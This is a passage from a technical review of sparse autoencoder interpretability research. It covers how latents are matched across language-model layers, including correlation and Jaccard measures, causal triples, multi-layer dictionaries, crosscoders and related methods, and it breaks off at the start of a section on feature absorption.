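
The Pearson correlation between two latents' activations equals 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Doubling all of a latent's activations doesn't change the correlation, so it needs no correction for the change of scale between layers that SAE Match handles by folding.

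Jaccard similarity ignores the strength of the activations. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which the two latents fire, it is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here is an invented sample of ten tokens, with latent P at one layer and latents Q and R at the next:

| Token | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
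| "same" in "the same day" | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| "same" in "the same old story" | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| "similar" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "alike" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| six other tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2 for P, 1 for Q and 0.4 for R. For P and Q, the numerator is 10 × 5 + 8 × 5 − 10 × 2 × 1 = 70, and the squared deviations sum to 126 for P and 40 for Q. The correlation is $70/\sqrt{126 \times 40}$, or 0.99. The Jaccard similarity is only 0.5, because P and Q fire together on two of the four tokens where either fires. P's weak responses to "similar" and "alike" barely affect the correlation, but the Jaccard similarity counts them as much as its strong responses. For P and R, the correlation is 0.56 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.25.

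*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) adds two one-sided measures. Necessity is the share of the later latent's firings on which the earlier one also fires, and sufficiency is the share of the earlier latent's firings on which the later one also fires. R has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.25 with respect to P, which is the pattern to expect from a fragment.

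These overlap measures depend on what counts as firing. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active only if it reaches 20% of its maximum activation. In the example, that rule removes P's two weak responses and raises the Jaccard similarity of P and Q from 0.5 to 1.

Latents can be matched by their activations even when the two dictionaries describe different vector spaces. *Convergent Learning* (2015) used correlation to match units between separately trained image networks, and *Towards Universality* (2024) used it to match latents between Pythia and Mamba, two language models with different architectures. Correlation would also work on Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries, which feature flow could not use.

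### Rare latents and the choice of text

Both measures are unreliable for latents that seldom fire. If two latents each fire once in the sample, on the same token, their correlation and Jaccard similarity are both 1, whatever they represent. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. In a sample of 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 of their model had ten or fewer joint firings, and with 10 million tokens the share was 86%. Most of these pairs are presumably unrelated, but a latent that fires on one token in a million would fire only about ten times even in the larger sample.

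Increasing the sample to 100 million tokens changed the correlations by 0.00019 on average. Nearly all of the billions of pairs have a correlation close to zero in any sample, so this average is weak evidence that the few high correlations between rare latents are stable.

Jaccard similarity is also limited when one latent is much rarer than the other. If one fires on 1,000 tokens and the other on 100, their similarity cannot exceed 0.1, even if the rarer latent fires only where the more common one does. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in a thousand would have a similarity of about 0.0005 by chance. A fixed cut-off therefore treats rare and common latents differently. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a latent new if its best Jaccard match is below 0.1. As a control, it compares each latent with random sets of tokens of the same size. These sets routinely fell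 below 0.1 too, so rarity accounted for part of the apparent novelty. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a similar control for matches between models, shuffling latents among others that fire about equally often. Because matching picks the best of thousands of candidates, a fair control should also pick the best of thousands.

The method of Cao and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because it can match two latents that never fire on the same token.

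Two latents can also look more or less similar depending on the text used to compare them, even if neither dictionary changes. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, trained dictionaries from different random starts on one layer of a small model trained on children's stories. They then divided each latent's share of the total squared activation among the latents in another dictionary, giving more to those that fired with it. In 91 of 120 tests, the division differed between stories about animals and stories about families.

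That experiment also shows that a match can be lopsided, which a single score for the pair would hide. In one pair, both latents responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, nearly 99% of the first latent's share went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's share.

### What passes through GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues applied these measures to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using one residual-stream dictionary of 24,576 latents per layer. They ran 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and compared each latent with every latent at the next layer, more than six billion pairs. They counted a latent as "passed through" if its correlation with at least one latent at the next layer was 0.95 or higher. A latent "disappears" if it has no match at the next layer by this threshold, and "appears" if it has none at the previous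 layer.

An experimenter chose the 0.95 correlation threshold by hand. Starting with pairs of latents correlated at about 0.5, the experimenter judged whether the two labels meant the same thing and moved the threshold up or down until the range was narrow. The labels, written by GPT-3.5, were often inaccurate. For instance, one layer-3 latent is labelled as firing on names followed by a country or position, but it fires on "aur", as does its layer-4 match, with which it has a correlation of 0.998. Errors like this make genuine matches look like mismatches, so they may have pushed the threshold too high.

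At this threshold, more than half of the latents appear and disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. The rest include some clear duplicates. In one chain from layer 0 to layer 5, each latent has a correlation of at least 0.96 with the next. Its labels include 'instances of the word "panic"', "Terms related to panic and anxiety" and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". These latents fire almost identically, but a reader going by the labels might count several concepts.

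Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the latents that disappear are still in the stream but missing from the next dictionary. They looked for the missing latents' directions in the part of the next layer's stream that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of them, and suggest that the latents no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged. However, if the next dictionary rebuilds an old direction from several new latents, the direction is still in the stream but does not appear in the reconstruction error. The test therefore makes it less likely that the SAE missed these latents, but it does not show that the model discarded the information.

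### Groups and combinations of latents

To find larger groups, they linked latents with similar firing into a network and ran algorithms to find densely linked communities. Many communities were simple chains with one latent per layer, which are good candidates for merging into one entry. Others contained several latents per layer. In one, a layer-2 latent fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a layer-4 latent is specific to court evidence. Merging that community would combine a broad concept with a narrower case of it. Another community covers the names "Allen" and "Adams", which have little in common beyond being names.

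Necessity and sufficiency also revealed combinations that resemble logical operations. These two examples had values of at least 0.999:

| Pattern | Earlier latents | Later latent |
|---|---|---|
| AND-like | places in the Baltic region; place names, especially Estonia | mentions of Estonia |
| OR-like | current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | the word "currently" |

In the AND-like case, the Estonia latent almost never fires unless both earlier latents do. If each earlier latent is active on at least 99.9% of the Estonia latent's firings, both are active on at least 99.8% of them. The Estonia latent could still fail to fire on some tokens where both earlier latents do, so it isn't necessarily a true AND. The "currently" latent fires almost whenever either earlier latent does, but it may also fire on other tokens. Estonia looks like a new, narrower concept, while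 "currently" looks more like two near-duplicates merging into one. Neither combination would pass a simple one-to-one test of sameness.

### High turnover and long persistence

These results seem to conflict with the work on Gemma 2 2B. Balagansky and colleagues found that matched latents were still similar after about five layers, and Laptev and colleagues cite that work as showing that most residual-stream latents change relatively little across layers. If half of the latents disappeared at random at each layer, the average latent would last two layers, and if 80% did, it would last 1.25 layers.

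Much of the difference may come from the threshold. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which several fragments divide the firings of one broad latent. They measure similarity by correlation without subtracting the means, which makes little difference for latents that rarely fire. The broad latent's similarity to each fragment is the square root of the fragment's share of its squared activation. A fragment with half has a similarity of 0.71, and one with 90% has 0.949. Under the 0.95 rule, a latent that loses a tenth of its squared activation to a more specialised neighbour therefore counts as having disappeared, and its slightly narrower successor counts as new.

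The measures differ too. Balagansky and colleagues averaged label ratings, so no individual pair had to be nearly identical. Laptev and colleagues checked only whether a predecessor was active, not whether the two latents fired in proportion. A latent can easily pass these tests with a correlation well below 0.95.

Differences between the models and dictionaries may explain some of the remaining gap. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so more may change from one layer to the next in GPT-2 small. The differences Paulo and Belrose measured between training runs could also make a latent appear to vanish in either model.

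In GPT-2 small, turnover increases in the later layers, while in Gemma 2 2B the later layers carry over more latents. A stricter threshold should reduce the number of matches everywhere, but there is no obvious reason for it to reverse the trend with depth.

The count of concepts therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Merging the passed-through latents at a threshold of 0.95 would remove fewer than half of the entries in the GPT-2 list. A lower threshold would remove more, but would also merge more latents that are related but not duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which studies image models, treats a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 as a sign of possible redundancy and notes that very similar latents are hard to tell from redundant ones.

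### When direction, firing and effect disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two latents' decoder columns does not constrain the similarity of their activations, or vice versa. Suppose the model's activation always lies along one direction, with varying strength. One latent could represent it when the strength is 2 or less, and another when it is above 2. These latents have identical decoder columns but never fire together. Now suppose two perpendicular directions always appear together with equal strength, and each has its own latent. These latents fire identically, but their decoder cosine is zero. The dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases, so training to reduce reconstruction error would not rule either out.

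Latents with similar decoder columns can also have different effects on the model's output. Suppose two columns share a large component $u$ and differ only in a small component, $+0.1v$ in one and $-0.1v$ in the other. Their cosine is 0.98, but if the rest of the model responds only to $v$, the two latents push the output in opposite directions. Suvorikova and colleagues measure what they call causal similarity by removing each latent's contribution, recording the change in the output, and checking how closely the two changes align across many inputs. Their results concern dictionaries at the same place in the model, but the same mismatches could occur between layers.

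*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) examined 100 Gemma Scope latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to reflect the tokens they fired on and promoted few related tokens in the output. In later layers, they tended to reflect the tokens they promoted instead. Two latents at different depths could therefore fire on the same text but affect the output differently.

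In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B whose activity was associated with answering from a supplied document rather than from memory. They amplified each latent on its own. Most had little effect, but a few each changed more answers than the whole group did when amplified together. Latents associated with the same behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how much they influence it.

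A latent's effects also vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) contrasts a latent for Paris, which should contribute similar information in many prompts, with one that supports copying, whose effect depends on what there is to copy. A test on a few prompts could mistake two different latents for duplicates or miss real duplicates.

### Latents that act together

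In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test how well cosine similarity identifies causes. They looked for triples of latents: a state latent $s$ in the residual stream before a layer, an update latent $u$ in the output of that layer's MLP block, and a target latent $t$ in the residual stream after the layer. Their main experiment used layers 7 and 8 of the small language model Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 33,024 latents that they trained themselves.

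They ran 20 million tokens and noted which latents were active and how much the MLP block changed each target. They then ranked the triples by an interaction score. If $z_t$ is the target's activation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over tokens, the score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}$$

where the conditions $s$ and $u$ mean that those latents are active. The score is high when the state and update latents together predict more target activity than their separate averages would suggest. Filtering reduced about 199 million candidate triples to 262,735.

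For each remaining triple, they found tokens on which both $s$ and $u$ fired, removed the update latent's contribution from the MLP output, and measured the target again. With $\tilde z_t$ as the target's activation after the removal, the ablation score is

$$A_z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t \mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}$$

Both formulas include a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Droste and colleagues counted an effect as strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations in either direction ($|A_z| \geq 2$). They found 38,125 strong triples, or 14.5% of those tested. In 88.0% of these, the target's decoder cosines with the state latent and the update latent were both below 0.7. In 62.1%, both were below 0.4.

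A high cosine was nevertheless a good sign of a causal link. Of the 3,211 triples whose update and target latents had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, nearly five times the overall rate. But these high-cosine triples made up only about 6% of all triples with a strong effect.

Some effects called "strong" may be small. An SAE latent is zero on most tokens, which keeps its standard deviation small. If the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, and a latent fires on one token in a thousand, always with the same strength, then two standard deviations are only about 6% of that strength. An effect of this size shows that the update latent influences the target, but the target might fire almost as strongly without it.

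The test on Gemma 3 4B gave a weaker result. Droste and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for layers 21 and 22, and tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. Of the 12,139 with strong effects, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7, and 18.9% had both below 0.4. Picking the 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosine would have found 68.2% of the strong ones. How often cosine misses strong effects therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the dictionaries and which triples researchers test, so the 88.0% figure should not be applied to Gemma Scope.

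### Why a missed cause is not a missed duplicate

The 88.0% figure is not an error rate for finding duplicates. Suppose a state latent represents Paris, an update latent represents the country a city belongs to, and together they activate a target latent for France. Removing the update latent switches the target off, but all three represent different things. A method for finding duplicates should not match them, and a low cosine would prevent a match.

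Droste and colleagues also selected triples in a way that tends to exclude duplicates. To keep the search manageable, they retained the triples with the largest product of the state activation, the update activation and the change the MLP block made to the target. If a concept stays in the residual stream, the MLP block changes it very little, so this product is close to zero and the triple is dropped. In the main test they removed only the update latent, so they did not measure whether the target depended on the state latent. Several triples can share the same update and target, so the number of triples, 38,125, is not the number of separate latents.

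The study matters more for tracing where latents come from than for counting concepts. Some of the latents that Laptev and colleagues classed as "From nowhere" may come from combinations of latents that point in quite different directions. A latent formed this way could well deserve its own entry in a count of concepts.

Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier latents in GPT-2 small and found that the average effect on later ones rose with all four of their firing measures, most weakly with Jaccard similarity. But removal tests can also miss real links. If two near-duplicates at one layer both feed the same latent at the next, removing only one of them may change nothing.

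### What would show that two latents are the same

The best evidence that two latents at different layers represent one concept would be that they fire in similar places and have similar effects. On new text, they should fire on the same tokens with proportional strength, and their firing should overlap much more than expected for latents that fire so rarely. The text should include cases where concepts that usually occur together appear separately, because otherwise two concepts can look like one. Adding or removing either latent should also change the model's output in similar ways across a range of contexts.

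A high decoder cosine would support the match, but a low one would not rule it out, because the model might represent a concept in different directions at different layers. Evidence that the later latent depends on the earlier one would suggest that the model carried the concept forward. A match does not require this dependence, since the model could compute the same concept twice, and the Paris example shows that dependence alone does not establish a match.

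| Criterion | What it requires | What it tests | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | the weights | whether two latents write similar directions | latents with one direction may fire on different text |
| Correlation or Jaccard similarity | both dictionaries run on the same text | whether they fire together | rare latents, and concepts that usually occur together |
| Removing the earlier latent | extra runs of the model | whether the later latent depends on it | a cause may have a different meaning, and a near-duplicate may hide a link |
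| Comparing effects on output | extra runs in many contexts | whether the model uses them alike | effects vary with context and depth |

A useful sample for comparing the "same" latents at layers 8 and 12 of Gemma 2 9B would include "same", "identical", repeated words, and Dutch sentences with *dezelfde*. If the layer-8 latent fired only on the English word while the layer-12 latent also fired on *dezelfde*, the earlier one would be at most a fragment of the later one. If they fired alike, the next step would be to remove each and compare how the model's predictions change. Even true duplicates might not have exactly the same effect, because removing the signal at layer 8 also removes it from the layers in between.

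## Dictionaries trained on several layers at once

Matching looks for repeats across dictionaries that were trained separately. Another approach trains latents that several layers share, so a concept that lasts from layer 8 to layer 12 can take up one entry instead of five. Some methods share a latent between layers when its direction is the same, and others when its activation is the same.

### One set of weights for every layer

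In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one ordinary TopK SAE on the residual stream after every layer of a language model. Each token supplies one vector per layer, and each vector is a separate training example. A latent therefore has the same encoder row and decoder column at every layer, but its activation can differ between layers.

Because the vectors get longer with depth, plain squared error would give the last layers more weight. Lawson and colleagues therefore divide the squared error by the variance of the vectors. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction.

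In the main experiments, 32 latents fire on each vector, and the dictionary has 64 latents for every entry of the vector. For Gemma 2 2B, a single dictionary of 147,456 latents covers the whole residual stream. Separate dictionaries of the same width for all 26 layers would have 3.8 million latents in total.

For Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, they also trained separate dictionaries of the same width (32,768 latents) and compared the FVU on every layer except the last:

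| Layer | Its own dictionary | Shared dictionary | Previous layer's dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.069 | – |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.473 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.474 |

The shared dictionary does almost as well as five separate ones with five times as many latents. A dictionary trained on one layer does badly on the next, so the residual stream changes a good deal between layers. The shared dictionary has to cover these changes as well as what stays the same.

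The result for Gemma 2 2B is less encouraging, even with about two and a half times as much training as for the Pythia models. The shared dictionary's FVU was 0.210, and substituting its reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 1.48, compared with 0.40 to 0.57 for the Pythia models.

### How far a latent spreads

To measure how many layers a latent covers, Lawson and colleagues treat its activations as a probability distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

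$$P(L=\ell \mid T=t, J=j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out. Two ratios summarise it:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

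$R_{\text{all}}$ measures how widely a typical latent spreads over many tokens, relative to the spread of all latents together. $R_{\text{token}}$ measures how much of a latent's spread occurs on a single token.

Suppose latent X fires only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, while latent Y fires equally at layers 4 and 8 on both tokens. Over the two tokens, each latent has an average layer of 6 and a variance of 4. Within a single token, the variance is 0 for X and 4 for Y, so $R_{\text{token}}$ is 0 for X and 1 for Y.

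Lawson and colleagues expected latents like Y, which switch on at some layer and stay on as the stream carries the information forward. Across eight models and 10 million tokens, $R_{\text{all}}$ was between 54% and 88%, but $R_{\text{token}}$ was only about 1% to 10%. Most latents fired at several layers over the whole sample but at only a few layers on any one token, a pattern much closer to X than to Y.

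Latents can still persist across a few layers when $R_{\text{token}}$ is low. In a 26-layer model with equal activity at every layer, the total variance would be 56.25. With an $R_{\text{all}}$ of 70% and an $R_{\text{token}}$ of 5%, the variance on a single token would be about 2, the same as for a latent equally active at five neighbouring layers. The same average could also come from many latents that fire at one layer and a few that fire at many layers. On the one prompt that Lawson and colleagues plotted, most latents were active at a single layer.

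TopK may also make latents look less persistent than they are. A latent becomes inactive at the next layer if 32 others have higher activations there, even if its direction is still in the residual stream.

This complicates the simple account of repetition, in which an early layer represents a concept and every later dictionary has to relearn it. A direction can also recur at different layers on different tokens. A latent for France, for example, might fire at an early layer on the word "France" and at a later layer where the model has inferred the country from "Paris". That latent would represent one concept, but the variance would look the same if the SAE had used one direction for two unrelated purposes.

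The spread may be short because the model represents the same information in different directions at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with a tuned lens, a linear map for each layer that translates its vectors into roughly the form they take at the last layer. They expected latents to cover more layers after the translation. The spread on single tokens increased, but $R_{\text{all}}$ fell to between 37% and 41%, so a change of direction explains at most part of the result.

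Latents in a shared dictionary seem to become more layer-specific as the dictionary gets wider. The average number of layers at which a latent fires often (on at least 10,000 of 10 million tokens) falls, as does entropy, which is highest when a latent is equally active at every layer. $R_{\text{all}}$ rises, which can happen because a latent active only at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4, even though it is active at fewer layers.

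### Copies inside a shared dictionary

A shared dictionary could still learn one latent for a concept at layer 3 and another for the same concept at layer 9. Lawson and colleagues looked for such copies by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder columns. For comparison, they generated one set of random vectors and another with as many noisy copies of each vector as the model has layers. The noise was as large as the original vectors, so two copies of the same vector had a cosine of about 0.5.

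The trained dictionaries had slightly more high-cosine pairs than random vectors, but far fewer than the noisy copies. On Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.25, against roughly 0.09 for random directions. The 0.25 average is slightly below the lowest similarity (0.28) in Llama Scope's group of latents for threats to humanity, so the typical nearest neighbour is at most a related latent, not a duplicate. The test would miss copies whose directions differ.

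### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder concatenates a token's activation vectors from several layers and reconstructs them all from one set of active latents. Each latent has a single activation per token and a separate decoder column for each layer. A multi-layer SAE latent instead has one direction shared across layers and a separate activation at each layer.

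McDougall and colleagues use a "weakly causal" version, in which a latent reads one layer and can write to that layer and later ones. This prevents it from using information from a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one. If latent $i$ reads layer $s(i)$ and has activation $f_i$, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{x}^{(\ell)} = b^{(\ell)} + \sum_{i:\,s(i)\le\ell} f_i\, d_i^{(\ell)}$$

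The squared error of the joined vector is the sum of the errors at the separate layers. With the same penalty as in the first Gemma Scope, the loss would be

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert x^{(\ell)} - \hat{x}^{(\ell)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $c$ to the stream at four layers, and each active latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. Four separate dictionaries need four active latents to represent the concept, for a total penalty of $4\lambda$. In a crosscoder, one latent can remove all $4c^2$ of squared error for a penalty of $\lambda$. Gemma Scope 2 trains towards a target L0 instead of applying a fixed penalty per latent, but sharing a latent across layers still leaves more active latents for other concepts.

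A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the MLP blocks. It takes the blocks' inputs at all layers and predicts their outputs. The stream's persistence cannot cause repetition in MLP outputs, but several blocks may each add to the same concept, and one latent can then account for all their contributions. The idea that a model spreads one feature over several layers this way is called cross-layer superposition. McDougall and colleagues cite it as a reason separate dictionaries can give an incomplete picture.

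Gemma Scope 2 includes both types, for the base and instruction-tuned models:

| | Crosscoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 models | all five sizes | 270M and 1B |
| Layers | four, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth | all |
| Widths | 65k, 262k, 524k and about 1 million | 262k and 524k |
| Target L0 | 50 and 150 | 50 and 150 |

The decoder needs weights for every pair of layers, so its size grows with the square of the number of layers. This is why the transcoders cover only the two smallest models.

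To save training time, McDougall and colleagues initialised these models with latents from the single-layer dictionaries. Their first attempt produced duplicates, so they then chose latents layer by layer, starting from the earliest, and for each one excluded the most similar latent in each later dictionary. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder column and the later latent's encoder row.

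Kaneko and colleagues' matrix contains the same products, which can also be high for latents with different meanings, such as "Paris" and "France". The rule might therefore remove some distinct concepts, though later training could recover them.

Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the layers' vectors. They gave this up because a single set of activations for all layers doesn't show how information moves between them. They also doubted that the same set would suit every layer, because early layers mostly represent the token itself, while later ones also represent its context.

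### One dictionary for a few similar layers

In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) shared dictionaries only between layers with similar activations. They measured the average angle between the residual-stream vectors at each pair of layers, then repeatedly merged the closest groups. They chose the smallest number of groups for which the largest angle within a group averaged less than 36 degrees. For each group, they trained one TopK dictionary on vectors from randomly chosen layers in the group. They left out the last layer, which behaves differently.

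The table compares the grouped dictionaries with a full-width dictionary for each layer. The last two columns give the FVU of the grouped dictionaries and of smaller separate dictionaries with the same total number of latents.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Latents, one dictionary per layer | Latents, one per group | FVU, grouped | FVU, smaller separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 135,168 | 73,728 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
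| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 376,832 | 147,456 | 0.138 | 0.146 |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 491,520 | 196,608 | 0.182 | 0.188 |

Grouping removed 45% to 61% of the latents and raised the FVU by only about 0.015. Most of this reduction was possible because a narrower dictionary reconstructs nearly as well as a wide one, not because about half of the latents were duplicates. Smaller separate dictionaries with just as few latents share nothing between layers, yet their FVU is only 0.006 to 0.008 higher than that of the grouped dictionaries. Sharing latents improves reconstruction slightly and helps the model's predictions more clearly, reducing the damage to them by 16% to 21%.

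The groups are also small. For Pythia-160M, they are five pairs of neighbouring layers, with layer 2 on its own, so a concept lasting five layers would still appear in three or four dictionaries. A single dictionary for all layers gave the worst reconstruction. The shared dictionary for Pythia-70M may have done better because it had four times as many latents per activation dimension.

Within a group, latents tended to be most active at one layer and less active at its neighbours, and their activity was more spread out across layers in the larger models. This agrees with the gradual decline in similarity that Balagansky and colleagues found for matched latents.

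### Choosing one layer for each token

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which uses a small router to choose a layer for each token. RouteSAE adds up the token's residual-stream vectors from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and multiplies the sum by a matrix to get a score for each layer. It then scales the vector from the highest-scoring layer by the router's probability for that layer, and a TopK dictionary shared across the layers reconstructs the scaled vector.

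Shi and colleagues found 22.5% more interpretable latents in a dictionary trained on several layers than in an ordinary TopK SAE trained on one layer, with 64 latents active. They counted a latent as interpretable only if it activated strongly in at least four passages.

RouteSAE reads each token at only one layer, so it cannot record the same concept twice for that token. But this doesn't show that the concept was the same at the layers it skipped. The method misses anything present only at those layers, as well as the repeats. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not yet optimized for discovering cross-layer features".

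A later comparison also casts doubt on how widely the router spreads its choices across layers. Shi and colleagues found that it gave more weight to the shallow and deep ends of its range than to the middle. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained RouteSAE on the same model and type of text, and their router chose a single layer 99.4% of the time. They found 2,784 interpretable latents with it, slightly fewer than the 2,916 in an ordinary TopK dictionary. They argue that training a router only to improve reconstruction doesn't teach it to pick the layer that matters to the prediction.

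For each token, ScopeSAE instead estimates how much setting each layer's vector to zero would change the probability of the next token, and the dictionary reconstructs the vector with the largest estimated effect. When Zeng and colleagues examined 100 latents, all the selected vectors for 87 of them came from one layer, and at least 80% did for 95 of them. Most latents in this shared dictionary therefore effectively belong to a single layer.

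Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest redundancy of the methods they tested, an average absolute cosine of 0.0202 over pairs of decoder columns. Random directions in this space would average 0.0176. This average is a poor measure of duplication, because each of the dictionary's 16,384 latents has only a few possible copies among thousands of unrelated latents. Even if every latent had one exact copy, the average would rise by only about 0.00006.

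### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

*ReSAE* keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but changes what it has to reconstruct. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers and fit a linear map with an offset from each one to the next. If $h^{(m)}$ is the activation at the $m$-th chosen layer, the next dictionary trains on the remainder:

$$r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - \left(A_m h^{(m)} + c_m\right)$$

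If a concept's vector passes unchanged from layer 6 to layer 12, the map can predict it, so it disappears from the remainder and the layer-12 dictionary doesn't need to learn it again. The same applies if the vector has rotated in a regular way, a case that matching by decoder cosine would miss. The method reconstructs the full layer-12 activation by passing the layer-6 reconstruction through the map and adding the layer-12 dictionary's output.

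On Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with 65,536 latents at each. On Gemma 2 9B they tried layers four, six and eight apart. The comparison with ordinary SAEs came out as follows:

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia-1.4B, with 40 to 320 active latents | 82.3% to 90.2% | 78.0% to 86.4% |
| Average cosine with the most similar decoder column, Pythia-1.4B, 80 active latents | 0.222 | 0.189 |
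| Rise in prediction loss with all chosen layers of Gemma 2 9B replaced in one run | 1.59 to 2.37 | 0.74 to 1.09 |

The cosine was lower for ReSAEs at every sparsity level, and the table shows the largest gap. Poduval and colleagues take this as a sign of less redundancy, but they don't specify whether the most similar column comes from the same layer's dictionary or from any layer's. If it comes from the same layer's, the result measures repetition within a dictionary and is only indirect evidence about repetition across layers. Either way, an average of 0.222 is well below the cosine that duplicates would have, so it mostly reflects loosely related latents.

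The better predictions on Gemma suggest that the remainders keep much of what the model uses. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because a ReSAE reconstruction at the fourth chosen layer also uses the active latents from the first three, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a misleading attribute without damaging the information useful to a classifier.

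The main limitation for an inventory is that one concept can be linearly predictable from another without being the same concept. If the model looks up a city's country between layers 6 and 12, a linear map might predict much of the France direction from the Paris direction. ReSAE would then remove France from the layer-12 remainder, although the model had only just computed it. The number of latents also stays the same, because each dictionary's width is set in advance, but what they represent should be closer to the "newborn" latents of feature flow than to a full list of the concepts present at a layer.

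### What a smaller shared dictionary can hide

A crosscoder can merge two concepts that always occur together. Suppose a Paris latent at layer 9 and a France latent at layer 12 fire on the same tokens with proportional strength. One crosscoder latent could replace both, with the Paris direction as its layer 9 column and the France direction as its layer 12 column. The error would be the same and the penalty would be halved. Nothing in the loss requires the two columns to be similar, so the inventory would have one entry for two steps of a computation. Comparing the columns would reveal some of these cases, but a low cosine similarity could also mean that one concept has changed direction between layers.

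A multi-layer SAE can also have the opposite problem of merging different concepts, because each latent has the same direction at every layer even when it fires on different text. A single latent might respond to legal language at layer 3 and to the names of rivers at layer 15. An explainer given the strongest examples from all layers together would probably describe only one of the two. Labelling the latent separately at each layer would reveal the difference, and removing it at each layer would show whether the model uses it in the same way.

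Some small inventories may come from poor training. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, only about 1,400 of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents (8.8%) ever fired. Shi and colleagues found only about 200 interpretable latents in their crosscoder, but caution that they had no official code to work from and that their activation threshold may not suit crosscoders.

The merges may also differ between training runs, as the latents of ordinary SAEs do. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders trained from different random starts at one combination of width and sparsity, so this can be checked. If the same latents cover the same layers in each run, the merges are more likely to reflect the model than randomness in training.

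## How one concept becomes several latents in one dictionary

Sharing a dictionary between layers removes some repeats, but several latents in the same dictionary can still cover one concept. Under the Gemma Scope loss, two identical latents that fire on the same tokens add $2\lambda$ to the penalty where one would add $\lambda$, so removing the copy lowers the loss. If the latents fire on different tokens, using one latent in their place does not lower the penalty, because it depends on how many latents fire on a token, not how many the dictionary holds. Dividing a concept among several latents can even lower the loss.

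### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the concept "dog" is present on 5% of tokens and "labrador" on 1%. Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" never occurs without "dog". The model represents them with perpendicular unit vectors, $v_d$ and $v_l$. The residual stream then contains $v_d$ alone on 4% of tokens, $v_d + v_l$ on 1%, and neither on the other 95%.

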